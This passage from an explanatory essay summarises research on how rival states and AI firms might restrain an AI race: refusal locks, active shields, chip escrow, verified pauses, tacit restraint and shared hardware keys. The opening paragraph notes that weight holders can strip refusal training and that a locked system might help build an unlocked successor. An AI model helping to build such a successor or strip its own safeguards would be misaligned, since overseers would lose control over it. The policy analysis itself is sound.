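Patell and Guest doubt that engineers could build such a lock soon. Developers don't know how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that define it) can easily undo the training that makes it refuse. A foreign government would have to be sure that every advanced system it knew of had the lock, and that no hidden systems existed. A system that refused to design weapons might still do general scientific research that led to weapons, or help build a successor without the lock. Requiring every generation to pass the lock on could prevent the latter, but it would make mistakes hard to correct, and somebody could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

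Active shields, which Drexler described in 1987, are weapons built so that they can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. This is more practical because the missile has to detect only its location, while a true shield has to determine whether an attack is under way. The owner could fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. Shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal and the owner couldn't secretly build ordinary weapons.

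Escrow changes q instead, because a winner that broke its promise would forfeit its deposit. But a patient aggressor could wait until it got the deposit back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing chips, since a country could house many of its AI chips abroad and keep using them remotely, so it would never need them back. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. The power-shift problem applies to deposits too, because a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force unless the host destroyed them first.

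A related mechanism would trigger the punishment automatically, for instance by cutting the power to the winner's military data centres when sensors detected that it had struck first. The nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar rule, under which United Nations sanctions returned after a party reported a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Sanctions can be lifted after a false alarm, but a country's defences would be much harder to restore if a sensor failure had led to their destruction.

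Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and far from obvious that it should. They hope that several weak measures together might be enough if rivals are unsure whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage. A government that is sure someone can would need the strong measures, which don't exist yet.

### How long a verified pause can last

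A mutual pause avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has won yet and each side can still respond to a breakout. Its weakness is that the parties have limited time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much they have and how that changes.

In his main example, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes.

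During the pause, however, both countries keep buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later runs on far more of it. If the follower complied for a year before starting one, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years of compliance only 5.7 months. The time left to respond has more than halved, although the visible gap has not changed.

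Gan then asks whether inspection can deter cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out undetected, and 1.0 if the rival catches it and the race resumes. At those values, breaking out is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. Keeping that chance constant as the window shrinks requires more frequent inspections, and neither country will spend more on them than it gains from the agreement. The required spending equals that gain when the window is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause, after which both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection.

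The agreement holds until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if it costs twice as much. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement ends at month 10.9. Gan also considers committing both sides to the same verified safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement to month 25.5. For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States and China pause for five years.

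All these dates come from an illustrative calibration. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides some of these choices. The prediction that the time to respond shrinks as long as chips accumulate is more reliable than the dates.

The main example is also a favourable one, because it treats the follower's own research as equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. A follower that had half the leader's computing power and relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months, too fast for the agreement to start at Gan's baseline cost. If two countries have equal capabilities, a secret advance immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. An agreement between them can start only if a breakout has to build a lead of at least 6.89 months before it becomes decisive. However, the follower in the main example never wins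 the overall race. Even if it overtakes the paused leader, the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and finishes first, so the breakout is dangerous only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead at once.

A 32% chance of discovery deters a rival with the payoffs Gan assumes, but it gives the abstainer little protection from a rival with different payoffs. If such a rival broke out, it would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 5.2 when it gains only 1.5 from the agreement. Even the most monitoring that both would pay for leaves the rival a 51% chance of success. This doesn't trouble the risk-neutral governments Gan assumes, but it should trouble a government that judges an agreement by its worst case.

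The leader must also be willing to restart when it discovers a breakout, and the fear of catastrophe that makes a pause attractive can make it unwilling. In the scenario from which Gan takes his technical figures, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk the leader would rather stay paused and let the rival go ahead, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of inspection deters a breakout. Safety research makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

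Rival states can inspect each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition and each checks the other's compliance itself. Neither would have to trust a common inspectorate, but each would have to let its main rival learn a good deal about its data centres. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, so his figures omit this exposure and would understate the total burden.

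Countries that withdraw lawfully should also have to give notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an agreement has a fixed expiry date, developers who expect it to lapse will prepare for that, and their preparations may look much like a breakout to outsiders.

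### Holding back without a promise

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other American developers supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a treaty, a payment or a regulator.

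In their model, each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady speed below that maximum. A disaster becomes possible only once either firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capabilities and falls, less steeply, with its rival's.

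The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this by an effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises the risk of racing from the point where capabilities and safety are level. In one of their examples, safety research moves at half the maximum speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profit twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers it. Racing is then the only stable outcome if the effective hazard is below 0.5 in the model's units. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and holding back are stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 1, holding back is stable but racing at all times is not. The lower limit reflects what two firms gain by growing together at full speed. The upper limit is higher because it reflects what a firm would lose by slowing down alone while its rival raced.

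In the middle range, a simple threat can maintain restraint. Each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and both race forever after a violation. This arrangement requires no promised share or trust in anyone's generosity.

But the threat works only if a firm can see what its rival is doing, and companies have more capable systems internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's progress becomes visible. A firm that speeds up secretly builds a lead during the delay and keeps it even if its rival then races. Their formula gives the longest delay that restraint can survive in the example above, assuming a constant hazard whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Below a hazard of 0.5, restraint fails however short the delay is, and at 1 or above it survives any delay. Between those values the length of the delay matters, and restraint can survive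 a delay more than twice as long at 0.9 as at 0.75. Hidden progress therefore does the most harm when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could admit evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, to track unreleased systems. However, openness can backfire. In a model of international races by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are nearly level compete harder.

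Recent commitments by American companies do little to limit speed. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that asks each company for internal controls, a team to check that they work, and audits. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord leaves each laboratory free to choose how much of its computing power goes into making AI more capable. In the paper's model, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6% when racing laboratories devote a quarter of their computing power to safety. It falls to 4.1% under a common rule that also limits every laboratory's research. These figures, like Gan's, are illustrative, but the gap between them is large.

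Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a firm that falls behind earns less, while a state that falls behind might lose its independence. Their model includes no broken promise that could leave one firm subordinate to another, so it shows when fear of a shared disaster is enough to restrain rivals who do not much fear each other.

### The price of being able to resume

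Anything that lets a country or company resume racing when it isn't paid its promised share also lets it break the agreement. This includes laboratories, engineers, chips and copies of recent models, and an inspector who finds them can't tell which use their owner intends.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced this problem since 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without weapons, several of them able to build some within a decade, objected to the unequal terms, and the final text promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager cite this as a bargain in which near laggards had enough leverage to get something in return. Some historians doubt that Washington saw it as a trade. There is also evidence that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, although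 one of the same studies found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. By 2004 at least 40 countries had the industry and scientists to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice. Only nine countries have them now, so most of those able to break out have not. But building a few bombs doesn't give a country lasting control of everyone else, whereas people fear that a breakout in AI would.

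The standard example compares two agreements to show how much reliability an abstainer should give up for the chance to resume the race if cheated. In the first, both sides dismantle their programmes, the rival is 97% likely to keep its word, and a cheated party has 0.1 units left. In the second, both sides keep their programmes in reserve, and a cheated party can resume the race with a 30% chance of winning. Because the rival can resume as well, it is more tempted to cheat. The second agreement is better only if the rival is still at least 94% likely to keep its word at γ = 1, or at least 57% likely at γ = 2.

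The very cautious party should accept a much less reliable rival if the programmes are kept in reserve, so that it can restart its own. But this holds only if disarming and then not being paid would leave it with less than racing and losing. If it would have 1 unit left instead of 0.1, the rival must be at least 96% likely to pay at both levels of caution, and keeping the programmes in reserve is worth hardly any extra temptation to break the promise.

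Gan's clock makes the second agreement harder to maintain, since programmes in reserve become more dangerous as chips accumulate. Freezing the number of chips would stop the clock, but the same chips run AI for ordinary customers, so a freeze would give up some of the benefits the two sides hoped to share.

Restraint might be less risky if each side could stop the other without keeping the means to race. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A party that had closed its own laboratories could still use its key to respond to a breakout. The key would also remain useful if the rival pulled ahead, unlike a programme that falls further behind every month. But the system would work only on chips fitted with a digital lock, so a country with a hidden stock of ordinary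 chips, or a factory that could make them, could evade it. A party could also threaten to withhold its key to extract concessions unrelated to AI. Finke's own recommendations assume that no such system exists, and Patell and Guest report that the necessary hardware may take several years to develop.
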